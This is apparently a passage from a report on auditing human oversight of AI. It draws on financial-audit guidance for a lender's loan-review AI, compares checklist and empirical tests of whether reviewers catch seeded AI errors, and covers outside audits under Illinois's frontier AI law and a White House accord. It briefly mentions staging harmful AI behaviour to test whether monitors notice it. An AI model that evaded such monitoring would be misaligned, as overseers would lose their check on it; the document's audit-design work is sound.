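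A signature shows that the reviewer reached the end of the procedure. The auditor also needs to know what the reviewer looked for, which differences they investigated, and whether their conclusions were right. The alert separates the design of a review from its operation. To judge the design, an auditor asks whether a competent person could catch an important error by following the procedure. A review may be too coarse if it covers only very large differences or compares only company-wide totals. To judge the operation, the auditor examines particular reviews.

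The alert's example is a company with four branches. Each month, the branch controllers compare expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, and investigate differences above a set amount. The auditor obtains the information a controller used, repeats the analysis, and compares the results. The auditor also checks the controllers' competence, what they discussed with the chief financial officer, and whether they corrected anything.

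An auditor could re-perform loan reviews in the same way, deciding each case from the file as the reviewer saw it, before looking at the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. A random sample of 60 cases would contain about three AI errors, while 60 low-confidence cases would contain about 12. Either sample would take 11 hours to re-read. The auditor would learn more about how reviewers handle errors from the low-confidence sample, but couldn't use it to estimate the error rate for all loans.

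Three other points in the alert carry over to AI oversight:

- An auditor can't infer that a control works from the absence of detected errors, and has to test the control directly. A quiet year at the lender might mean good review or undetected mistakes.
- If a review relies on a computer-generated report, the auditor must also test whether the report is complete and accurate. A perfect coverage figure is worthless if the software omits cases from the queue.
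- Results go out of date. An auditor who tested the lender's reviewers in June would have found a catch rate near 70%. After the new model and the rise in applications in October, a conversation with the manager would not have been enough to extend that finding to December.

The PCAOB also treats testers as less objective if they report to the people who run the controls they test, so the lender's quality team should not report to the head of lending operations.

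The comparison is limited because an accountant can often recalculate the right figure, while an auditor of AI review will meet cases where the right decision is disputed. Like the lender, the auditor should report these cases separately.

### Checklists and empirical tests

Auditors who assess compliance with the EU's AI Act will face a similar choice of evidence. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes of testing. At one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. At the other, researchers run an empirical test in which reviewers monitor the system for a set time, and measure whether the reviewers detect bad outputs and correctly override them.

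| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, and familiar to auditors | High, with specialists needed to design and interpret studies |
| Main validity problem | An organisation can satisfy every item without effective oversight | Results may not carry over to other settings, systems or staff |
| Difficulty of definition | The list can grow without end, from skills to maximum shift lengths | Some aims, such as fairness, lack an agreed right answer |
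| How often to repeat | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps after each update or change of staff |

The vagueness of the law limits both methods. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and an organisation can explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best available. Small firms without compliance departments may be too unsure of the rules to use AI at all.

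Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a clear result can also be misleading. The lender would have passed all three example checklist items in the quarter when its reviewers caught only half of the seeded errors.

The checklist would be better used to find failures. If a system has no stop button, for example, a checklist can identify that without an experiment. An organisation that passes should then go on to a test, at least for systems that can do serious harm.

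Cost is also a weaker objection for a single organisation than for a regulator that wants general findings. Comparing several ways of explaining AI outputs may take a series of studies, but the lender needs to know only how its own reviewers perform on its own cases. Its 80 test files each quarter take about 15 hours of reviewers' time, plus preparation. A firm with two reviewers and a few dozen cases a year couldn't get a precise catch rate this way, but it could have an outside specialist re-read every case.

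### The case for an outside auditor

The EDPS argues that human oversight needs regular external audits to be effective, and that auditors should examine the people as well as the system. It wants them to consider how heavily operators depend on the AI, whether operators should form their own judgement before seeing its output, whether the screens and alerts are usable, and whether training and workplace culture encourage people to disagree.

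External auditors have less reason to protect the programme's reputation, and may notice an assumption that everyone inside shares. But the EDPS offers no evidence that external audits improve oversight. Its example, Eticas's audit of VioGén, shows how little an auditor can do without access to the data, which Spain's Interior Ministry withheld.

The lender's contract with an auditor should therefore guarantee that the auditor chooses the cases, sees the original files and logs, plants some errors that the quality team hasn't seen, and interviews reviewers without their managers. It should also guarantee that the report goes to the board before anyone in lending can edit it. The lender still pays the auditor, who may feel pressure to be lenient in order to be hired again next year. Changing auditors every few years, in line with Laux's proposal for rotation, reduces that pressure, but each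 new auditor has to learn the system.

### What outside audits of AI developers cover

Lawmakers have begun to require outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, which also regulate these companies, don't require independent audits.

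Under the Act, large frontier developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors need proven expertise in the safety of frontier models, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted report.

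These guarantees of independence are stronger than those most private audits offer, but the audit assesses compliance. If a developer promises in its safety framework that people will review certain AI actions, an auditor could check whether they did, but that would not establish how many dangerous actions the reviewers caught.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord has four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (accord text in *White House Releases 4-Point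 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method (*US AI accord*, Business Standard).

None of the four commitments mentions human reviewers or a test of their performance. The wording allows such a test, since a company's controls may include people who watch for harmful behaviour. An auditor could stage such behaviour in a test environment and record whether the reviewers notice and stop it. But a company could comply with the accord even if its auditor only confirmed that the reviewers were on duty.
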